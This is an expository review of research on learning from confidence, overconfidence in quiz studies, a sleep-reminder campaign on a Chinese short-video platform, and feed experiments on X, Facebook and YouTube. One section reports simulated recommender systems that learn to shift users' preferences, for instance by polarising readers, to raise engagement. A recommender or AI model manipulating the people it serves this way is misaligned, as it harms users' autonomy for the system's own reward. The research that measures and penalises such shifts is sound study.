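Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024), in *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*, looked for this kind of learning. They had 23 people judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Participants gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. After each answer, they could bet on it, which doubled the gain or loss. They then saw their points on a random half of the trials. On the other half, they saw two question marks and had to work out for themselves how they had probably done.

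After participants saw that they had won points, they tended to repeat their answer the next time the dots moved in the same direction, and after a loss they tended to change it. On trials without feedback, they were more likely to repeat an answer they had bet on than one they had not. They seem to have treated their own confidence as if it were positive feedback.

Balsdon and colleagues compared three mathematical models of this learning. All three rest on a standard rule:

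change in the learner = learning rate × (points received − points expected)

With a learning rate of 0.1, someone who expects half a point and receives one raises her expectation by 0.05. If she expected the full point, her expectation stays the same. When no points appear on the screen, the rule has no result to compare with her expectation. One model therefore learned only from trials with feedback. Another used confidence in place of the missing surprise, so that a confident answer counted as a small success. The model that described people best used confidence on every trial, including those with feedback, where confidence adjusted what the learner expected to win.

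Balsdon and colleagues do not claim that the model captures exactly how people learn, and it did not reproduce some features of participants' behaviour. The researchers also told participants to think about how many points they had won, which people may not do when nobody asks. Because participants got real feedback on half of the trials, they never had to rely on confidence for long.

Whether learning from confidence works depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy. In this experiment, participants were more accurate when they bet. Suppose the birdwatcher feels sure of 60 songs out of 100 and is right about 54 of them. If she treats all 60 as confirmed, nine in ten of her lessons are true. If the six errors are scattered across different birds, later hearings will mostly outweigh them. But if all six come from the garden warbler, which she always takes for a blackcap, she feels sure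 each time she hears it, counts that as a success, and ties the song more firmly to the wrong bird. Good calibration overall does not correct this mistake, because her 54 right answers are about other birds.

*Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that well-placed confidence helps people learn. In the study, 40 people tried to learn the correct length of an interval by pressing a button when they thought it had passed. After each press, they estimated how far off they had been, reported how sure they were of that estimate, and then saw their actual error. People whose confidence matched the precision of their estimates learned faster. A possible reason, based on a mathematical model, is that someone who knows her finger slipped will not needlessly revise her idea of the interval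 after a miss.

These participants had feedback on every trial, so their confidence helped them interpret outcomes but did not have to substitute for missing ones. The researchers also did not assign anyone to be well calibrated, so people who are good at judging their own performance may simply be better learners.

Researchers know less about how confidence develops when people learn a concept without feedback. *Towards a model of confidence judgements in concept learning* tested leading accounts of confidence on such a task and found that they did not predict people's ratings accurately. Measures that took account of each person's pattern of answers did best.

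### The dispute over quiz questions

Much of the laboratory evidence for overconfidence comes from quiz questions. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991) that the way researchers choose these questions can itself produce overconfidence. When people don't know an answer, they use clues that have worked before. Suppose that when only one of two cities has a team in the top football league, that city is larger 80% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience will correctly be 80% confident that the city with the team is larger. If a researcher who wants interesting questions picks 20 such pairs, ten of which are exceptions, this person will get half of them right and appear overconfident by 30 points, although she has made no mistake about cities in general.

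Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people which of two randomly drawn German cities had more inhabitants. Participants' average confidence nearly equalled their accuracy on these questions, but exceeded it by about 14 percentage points on ordinary general-knowledge questions. Peter Juslin reached a similar conclusion in 1994. In 2000, Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed studies that used questions with two possible answers and found little overconfidence where the questions were representative of their subject.

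They also challenged the finding, prominent in the 1981 review, that people are more overconfident on harder questions. On a question with two possible answers, nobody has reason to state less than 50% confidence. If people get only 40% of a set of tricky questions right, they will look overconfident even if they state 50% confidence on every one.

Other researchers replied that overconfidence persists even with fairer questions. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) drew pairs of American states at random, and people were still much too confident about which state had the higher voting rate or high-school graduation rate. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues used methods meant to separate real bias from statistical side effects, and found little overall overconfidence on questions with two answers but a great deal when people had to give a range that they were fairly sure contained the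 true number. Similarly, the 1981 review had found that ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

The objection is therefore stronger against claims that people are overconfident by some fixed amount than against the claim that they are ever overconfident. It does little to explain the pneumonia estimates, because nobody picked the patients for being tricky. Chance errors in the doctors' estimates would explain part of the gap, since the patients rated at 90% will include many whom the doctor happened to rate too high. But Dawson also cites physicians who gave patients with sore throats an average 62% chance of a streptococcal infection when 8% had one, and chance errors seem unlikely to move an average that far.

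The dispute applies more directly to general-knowledge surveys. The Behavioural Insights Team cites recent surveys in which 80% to 90% of people were overconfident, and stresses that the samples represented the general public. But the objection is about how the questions were chosen, which a representative sample of people does not address.

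## A sleep-reminder campaign that changed a video recommender

A recommender gets no reactions to the videos it leaves out, just as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue that this missing feedback explains why a campaign urging people to go to sleep kept them on their phones for longer.

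The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, reminding viewers that it was late and time to go to bed. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to every reminder clip's score, making the clips more likely to appear in their feeds. Each user's bonus ended once one clip had appeared. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the bonus directly changed at most one in about 3,200 of that user's recommendations over the eight days.

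Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time on it overall. A separate analysis by week gives slightly different figures for the campaign and shows what happened afterwards:

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
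|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | no clear difference |

The effect on late-night use is much better established than the lasting effect on total use. The first pair of figures comes from 1.6 million daily records, eight per user, and their stated precision is probably too high because one person's days resemble each other. The weekly analysis avoids this problem by using one record per user. The late-night effect in that analysis is still almost four standard errors from zero after eight weeks. The effect on total use is never much more than two standard errors from zero once the campaign is over, and by the seventh week it is too small to distinguish from chance.

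Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, their effect on the people who received them must have been very large. Luo and colleagues estimate that the clips raised those people's late-night use by 93%. That percentage is too high, because they divided the increase by the average for all users, and a third of the sample never opened the app at those hours. But even a much smaller increase would be a remarkable response to one short clip. The reminder may have worked as intended for users who had not been on the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

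### Missing reactions and exploration

Suppose a system has shown Topic A thousands of times, and users have clicked on it half the time. It has shown Topic B ten times and got 3 clicks. Users would actually click on B 60% of the time, but about one in 18 topics that good would get 3 clicks or fewer in their first ten showings. The system always shows the topic with the higher estimate, so it shows A, at 50%, and never shows B, at 30%. Because it gets no more data about B, its mistaken estimate never changes. If B were instead a poor topic that had started well, the system would correct its mistake, because it would keep showing B until the estimate fell.

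Now suppose the system shows B once every 20 turns, whatever the estimates are. This is called exploration. On average, B's estimate will pass 50% after about 20 more showings, or 400 turns. The system then switches to B and shows A occasionally instead. It now gets about 595 clicks per 1,000 turns, up from 500. If users had clicked on B only 30% of the time, exploring would have reduced clicks by about 10 per 1,000 turns.

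A system that never explores is called greedy. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that such a system can be relied on to find the best option if learning the true value of an inferior option is always enough to reveal that it is inferior. For instance, if the system were programmed with the fact that the click rates for A and B add up to 110%, it could calculate from A's 50% that B's rate is 60%. Without a link of this kind, the system has some chance of settling permanently on an inferior option. A wide variety of users can sometimes supply the missing information without deliberate exploration.

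Platforms have reasons to avoid exploring. Slivkins and colleagues point out that today's user gets worse recommendations while the benefit goes mostly to later users. The benefit is also hard to measure. In an ordinary experiment, both groups of users share the same videos, so a video that exploration makes popular in one group can spread to the other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore divided the videos as well as the users when they tested exploration on a large short-video platform. In the group with slots reserved for new and rarely watched videos, about 50% more videos went on to attract a large audience within three months, counting only reactions after a video had lost its reserved slot. The platform had evidently been overlooking many videos that people would like.

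Exploration does not always help. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *From Waste to Discovery* that simply boosting rarely shown items on the shopping platform Taobao brought no significant gain in discovery and put engagement at risk. The ranking models tended to overestimate items they had little information about.

### How one clip could change the feed

Luo and colleagues think that the sleep campaign worked as exploration by accident. They propose the following steps:

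1. The system's estimate of some users' interest in celebrity videos is too low, so it seldom shows them any.
2. Because these users see few such videos, they produce few reactions that could correct the estimate.
3. The bonus puts a celebrity's clip in the feed, and some users respond well to it.
4. Their reactions become part of the data from which the system learns.
5. The system raises its estimate and shows these users more celebrity videos and more of what celebrity fans tend to watch. It continues to do so after the bonus has ended.
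6. The feed now suits these users better, so they stay longer.

The second step leaves a question open. Even users who rarely see celebrity videos will see one occasionally, so the system should slowly correct itself without any campaign. Luo and colleagues answer this with an "inaction zone", a range within which the estimate can move without changing what the system recommends. They assume that each change of policy has a cost, such as retraining or engineering work, so the platform makes a change only when the expected gain is larger than the cost. Leaving aside chance errors, their model amounts to this:

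new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × true preference

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when users' reactions are more informative. Suppose a user's ideal feed would contain 6% celebrity videos, the current feed contains 2%, and the feed changes only when the estimate moves by more than one percentage point. If *w* is 0.1 in an ordinary week, the new estimate is 2.4%, which is inside the inaction zone, so the feed stays at 2%. If the campaign raises *w* to 0.5, the new estimate is 4% and the feed changes to match it.

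The inaction zone is an assumption of the model, and nobody observed one on the platform. Luo and colleagues describe the updating rule as a convenient simplification. It is also unclear how the system could learn so much about one person from a single clip. It could learn more by pooling the reactions of many users, but that might also change the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that it would make their estimates of the effect too low.

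### Testing the explanation

The researchers inferred that the system had updated from changes in what users were shown, rather than observing it directly. In the treatment group, the share of gaming videos in the feed rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% of all recommendations to about 4.07%, and stayed at that level for the next eight weeks. The shares of anime and sports videos also rose, while those of car, book and military videos fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment. This pattern is the best evidence for the fifth step, because it is hard to see why a reminder to sleep would otherwise increase the shares of those categories.

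The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than that of games. If the system had discovered a neglected interest in celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to gain the most. Some of the shift might also have happened without any learning. If people watch more games and anime at night than during the day, a group that stays up later will have more of both in its average feed.

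Luo and colleagues considered several rival explanations. If the clips' novelty had caused the extra viewing, that viewing should have centred on the clips and soon faded. If the celebrities had persuaded people that late-night viewing was enjoyable, that effect should also have worn off. The extra late-night use fell by about half in the first week after the campaign but then declined slowly, and the feed also changed in categories unrelated to sleep.

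Advertising is harder to rule out, since the clips may have reminded people how much they liked celebrities. To test this, the researchers looked separately at which videos the system recommended and what proportion of those videos people played. Advertising should have increased that proportion most in categories close to celebrity entertainment, but the proportion rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content (*p* = 0.23). Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. But the proportion could also have risen because users had become keener on the app's short videos in general. The treatment group didn't watch more live streams, so it is less likely that they had become keener on the whole platform.

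Habit deserves more weight than Luo and colleagues give it. They argue that habit would have made people repeat their old viewing patterns, and the feeds changed instead. But someone who stays up late for a few nights may form a new habit, and the system would then adapt to what she watches at 2 a.m. The effect on late-night use lasted longest, as we would expect if people had formed new habits.

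The model also implies that the campaign should have changed feeds most where the system had the most left to learn. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting. The share of that content rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second and third groups and did not rise in the group that already had the most. This fits the model, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

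A better test would show some users the extra videos while keeping their reactions out of the training data. *PIE* (2023) describes a four-week experiment of this kind on Facebook Watch, a video service. One group saw exploratory videos, but the system did not learn from the results. A second group saw no exploratory videos but used a system that had learned from such results. A third group had both the videos and the learning, and even there, how much people watched and how often they came back did not change significantly. This makes the size of the sleep campaign's effect more surprising, though it does not refute the account of the campaign, because the videos and the platform were different.

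### Finding a preference or creating one

In the model of the sleep campaign, each user's preferences are fixed. Users already liked celebrity videos, and the recommender detected this preference. The data would look much the same if the clip and the videos that followed it had caused users to like celebrity videos. Either way, the platform gains viewing time, so some researchers worry that a system rewarded for engagement could learn to change its users' preferences instead of serving the ones they have.

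*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea. The user's preferences at step *t* are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the chosen item's features are another list, *x*ₜ. Engagement is their dot product, *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, which is large when the item has features the user likes. What the user sees at step *t* also influences her preferences at the next step, *u*ₜ₊₁. A system trained only on the user's next reaction gains nothing from that influence, but one trained on total engagement over many steps can benefit from showing an item that gets little engagement now if it makes the user easier to please later.

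For example, suppose a reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article she sees annoys her and makes her a tenth more likely to click on left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75%. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. A system that maximized total clicks would therefore show her some right-wing articles, even though one that maximized only the next click would never do so.

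*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated readers much like this one. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. With left-wing readers, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their views, showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It showed centrists what they already liked, because it could not usefully shift their preferences.

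Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" when it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. A system may change preferences as a side effect, so the definition also requires that its choices depend on the change.

The simulation shows that a program can find this strategy when it is available, and the researchers made it available by assuming that opposing articles polarise people. The strategy earned little more reward than a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. But the crude policy would also have polarised some readers by accident, so the comparison does not show how well a system could do without polarising anyone.

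Training a system only on the next reaction is a simple remedy that can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They simulated a news recommender that predicted clicks. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 copies of the recommender at once and regularly replaced the weakest with slightly altered copies of the strongest. This selection favours a copy whose users have become easier to predict, even if that copy was never trained to look ahead. Accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The simulation had drift built in, so the finding is that the selection method made it worse.

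Carroll and colleagues tried to measure and penalise such shifts. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences the simulated users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender trained on | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
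| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained on long-term engagement scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to produce and worst by the other two measures. The one trained on the next reaction also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would have been without the recommender's influence. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would reveal the incentive to shift preferences, and they warn that real users are more complicated.

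It is also hard to decide which shifts to penalise. A random feed is a strange standard for how someone's tastes should develop, and people often welcome a new interest. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may change a person's preferences, with particular concern for changes that leave the person worse off. Such a limit would still need a baseline for measuring the change.

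### Evidence from real platforms

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Several later studies show how quickly feeds respond to users, but not how much they influence users' preferences. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) followed 32 test accounts with assigned interests. Videos matching an account's interest soon made up around 70% of its feed. When an account had both a polarising interest and a neutral one, TikTok generally shifted its feed towards the neutral one, although political videos kept their share. This shift would be surprising in a system that gained by polarising its users, but neutral videos may simply be more common.

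*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that differences of a few seconds to a minute in simulated viewing time changed the recommendations for at least the next 50 videos. Both audits used test accounts, which have no preferences of their own, so neither can show how a feed affects a person's preferences.

The sleep campaign involved real people, but Luo and colleagues recorded how long users spent on the app and what they watched, not what they believed. They did not ask whether users had come to like celebrities more, whether they believed the sleep advice, or how sure they were of anything. Viewing habits are not a reliable measure of belief, since someone who watches videos until 3 a.m. may still be convinced that they should be in bed.

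Such studies are difficult to run. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that research on real platforms tends to be short and constrained by the platforms' policies, while simulations depend on their assumptions. But a platform can ask its users what they believe. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the film website MovieLens that randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user and asked people about films they had not yet seen. The recommendations changed what people believed about the films, and those beliefs helped explain what they went on to watch. Recommendations also made people more certain about the films they had been least sure of, which would be an improvement only if their expectations of those films were right.

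## Experiments on the feeds of X and Facebook

The sleep campaign changed what people watched for weeks, but nobody asked the viewers what they believed. Since 2020, researchers who study politics have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people on X, Facebook and other sites and then surveyed their opinions. Some of these experiments found effects and others did not, partly because they changed the feeds in different ways.

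### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on it. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second.

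Before the experiment, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment made some people in each group switch feeds and kept the others on the same feed, so the study was in effect two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

| Average at the end | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
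|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of priorities that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning on the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. Issues such as inflation, immigration and crime rose by 4.7 percentage points as a share of people's priorities (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). The share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a positive view of Zelensky fell by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). All three intervals start close to zero, so any one of these effects could be very small. The best evidence is an index that combines every question on policy and current news, because it does not depend on selecting the questions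 that moved. The index rose by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average.

Switching the algorithm off changed each of the three answers by a point or less, and none of the changes is distinguishable from chance. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.017. Judging from the published *p*-values, the sum of the two effects is almost three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry. For the Trump question alone, the asymmetry could easily be due to chance.

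Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation). The combined measure of the two moved by less than 0.005 standard deviations either way. But it covers only 3,337 people and leaves out most independents, while the shifts in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents. The null result therefore provides little evidence about some of the people whose opinions moved.

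### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts by political activists made up 27% of the algorithmic feed and 22% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one. Conservative posts were somewhat more common in the algorithmic feed (17.1% against 14.6%), and liberal posts were slightly more common (33.0% against 32.0%).

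The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that people follow some of the activists whom the algorithm shows them. Posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed, so they keep arriving after the user has switched the algorithm off. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow three activists who each post 20 times a day. If she returns to the chronological feed, the three activists will supply 60 of its 160 daily posts.

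The researchers could check part of this explanation among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was also 9.0 percentage points higher in the switchers' chronological feeds (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5), so they would have seen more of these posts even if they had switched back. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

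But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The case for a lasting effect rests on comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default. The first group was slightly older, used X more often and had a higher share of college graduates (63% against 56%). Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. Still, people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that the surveys did not record, such as a desire for control, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that this could contribute to the asymmetry.

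Newly followed accounts are also unlikely to explain the whole effect. The share of people following any conservative account rose by less than four points, while views of Zelensky moved by more than seven, so some people probably changed their minds because of what the algorithm showed them directly. Opinions can persist even when the feed no longer reinforces them. Someone convinced by a run of posts that crime is the country's main problem may still think so after the posts stop. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of them.

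The estimated effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come from 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample. It is also uncertain how many participants used the feed they were paid to use. About 85% of all participants said they used it always or most of the time. The figure was 89% among the minority who installed a browser extension that recorded their use, but people willing to install research software may be unusually conscientious. This weakness probably matters less than it seems, because people who ignore their assignment make the groups more alike, which would usually hide an effect rather than create one.

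The age of the data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what X does now. The experiment took place a year before Elon Musk, the platform's owner, endorsed Trump, and X has since changed its ranking, including the large weight it once gave to replies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán says the results could be different today or in another political culture. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, adds that a system built to hold attention might amplify the left in a country where left-wing posts are the most engaging.

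### Removing the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment had a different result from the one on X. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, hostility towards the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly.

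Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims. The other experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 people. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), these people saw much less political news, and their political attitudes stayed the same. But they ended up knowing less about the news, so the accuracy of people's beliefs can change even when their attitudes do not.

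Removing Facebook's algorithm from people who have used it for years tests only what happens when it stops, so the test cannot rule out an earlier effect on opinion. The same test on X also found no effect, although switching the algorithm on there did have one. The X result does not prove that Facebook's algorithm once changed its users' opinions. Gauthier and colleagues say that evidence on switching algorithms on is still needed from other platforms.

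The Facebook experiment also changed the participants' feeds without changing what other people posted. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and publishers will write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the work by Guess and colleagues. It also reports a test on Twitter in which users rated how each post made them feel about each political side. Posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from the chronological feed did. The test does not show whether such reactions would fade before a survey weeks later or add up.

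Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to estimate what would happen if everyone changed feeds at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, they fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more of these accounts, and the accounts' audiences overlapped more. An experiment that compares individuals within one unchanged network would miss this. But the model tracks retweets, not opinions, and it reproduced the real separation between audiences only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61).

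Finally, the experiments may have been too short to detect a gradual rise in polarization. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* notes that the three Facebook experiments estimated the effect on hostility between parties at less than 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks. Nationally, that hostility has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. If a feed added 0.03 standard deviations every six weeks, it could produce the entire national rise in under five years, and these experiments would barely have detected it. Nobody has shown that effects accumulate like this, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

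### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more untrustworthy material. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one aspect of the feed. *Science* published the work in 2025.

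The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's algorithmic feed on X before it appeared. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a random half of participants. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds into the feeds of a random half. Both experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days.

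| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth while using the feed (0–100) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

People also reported about five points less anger while scrolling when the hostile posts were gone, and about five points more when there were extra ones. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

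This is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. Most participants noticed nothing unusual about their feeds, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The sizes of the effects are less certain. Removing an average of 85 hostile posts a day changed feelings about as much as adding 11, which would be odd if every post had the same effect. The added posts may have been more prominent, or the similarity may be due to chance, since the intervals are wide. The effects were small, about two degrees on a hundred-degree scale measured one day after the experiment ended, though Piccardi and colleagues equate them with three years or more of rising hostility in the United States.

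The result also limits what we can infer from the asymmetry on X, because it shows that removing the right thing from a feed can change people within a week.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Many critics have said that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers into ever more partisan videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants.

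In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos. For a random half of them, two recommendations shared the political slant of the last video and two opposed it. For the rest, three shared it and one opposed it. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and right after it, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

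The slanted recommendations had almost no effect on opinion. In one experiment, they shifted the opinions of conservatives by 0.03 on the scale, and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The other estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and showed some participants increasingly extreme ones, but this had no substantial effect on attitudes either.

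Liu and colleagues answer the objection that 23 minutes is too short by pointing to other persuasion experiments, many of which found clear effects even though the median exposure in their sample of studies was under two minutes. This is partly fair, but they overlook how little the two groups' viewing differed. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and the corresponding difference for conservatives was 12 points. Each person made four choices, so the difference was between a quarter and half of one video per person. The typical persuasion study compares people who saw a message with people who did not. When Liu and colleagues made a comparison closer to that, by randomly giving moderates a liberal or a conservative first video, opinions moved by two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations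 that the experiments could reliably detect.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that a somewhat slanted recommender quickly radicalises the average viewer. They do not test months of use, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Five alternative feeds for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest and newest of these experiments. It recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave some of them one of five alternative rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers. One ranking favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same while also pushing down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language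 model predicted would appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, partly because people felt less warm towards their own party. The clearest effects came from the ranking that pushed down outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044).

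An effect this small is easy to miss. The Facebook experiments of 2020 could not exclude effects of up to 0.03, and this one is just below that, so their null results and the positive one here may not conflict. The evidence for the effect is not overwhelming. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten outcomes. If the rankings had done nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. Three passed it, and the estimates for hostility had the same sign for all five rankings, which makes luck less plausible. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing the whole platform might have a larger effect.

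Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new rankings. They spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but about 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that a platform's current ranking may not be the most engaging one.

Stray and colleagues also gave participants a news quiz. In each survey, participants saw five political headlines, two of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and judged whether each was true. None of the rankings, including the one that added news, significantly improved scores, although people's feelings about the other party did change.

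### How sure people were

None of these experiments had people's confidence in their opinions as a main outcome. They measured opinions, warmth, emotions, trust, behaviour and sometimes knowledge. Scales of warmth or agreement don't measure confidence, because a person can hold an extreme view tentatively or a moderate one with complete certainty.

A yes-or-no question can't show whether the 5.5-point rise in people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable came from undecided users whom the feed swayed slightly or from users it convinced thoroughly. Someone who goes from 45% to 55% sure changes their answer, while someone who goes from 60% to 95% doesn't. A slight shift should be easier to reverse, so how long the effect on X would last depends partly on which kind of change occurred.

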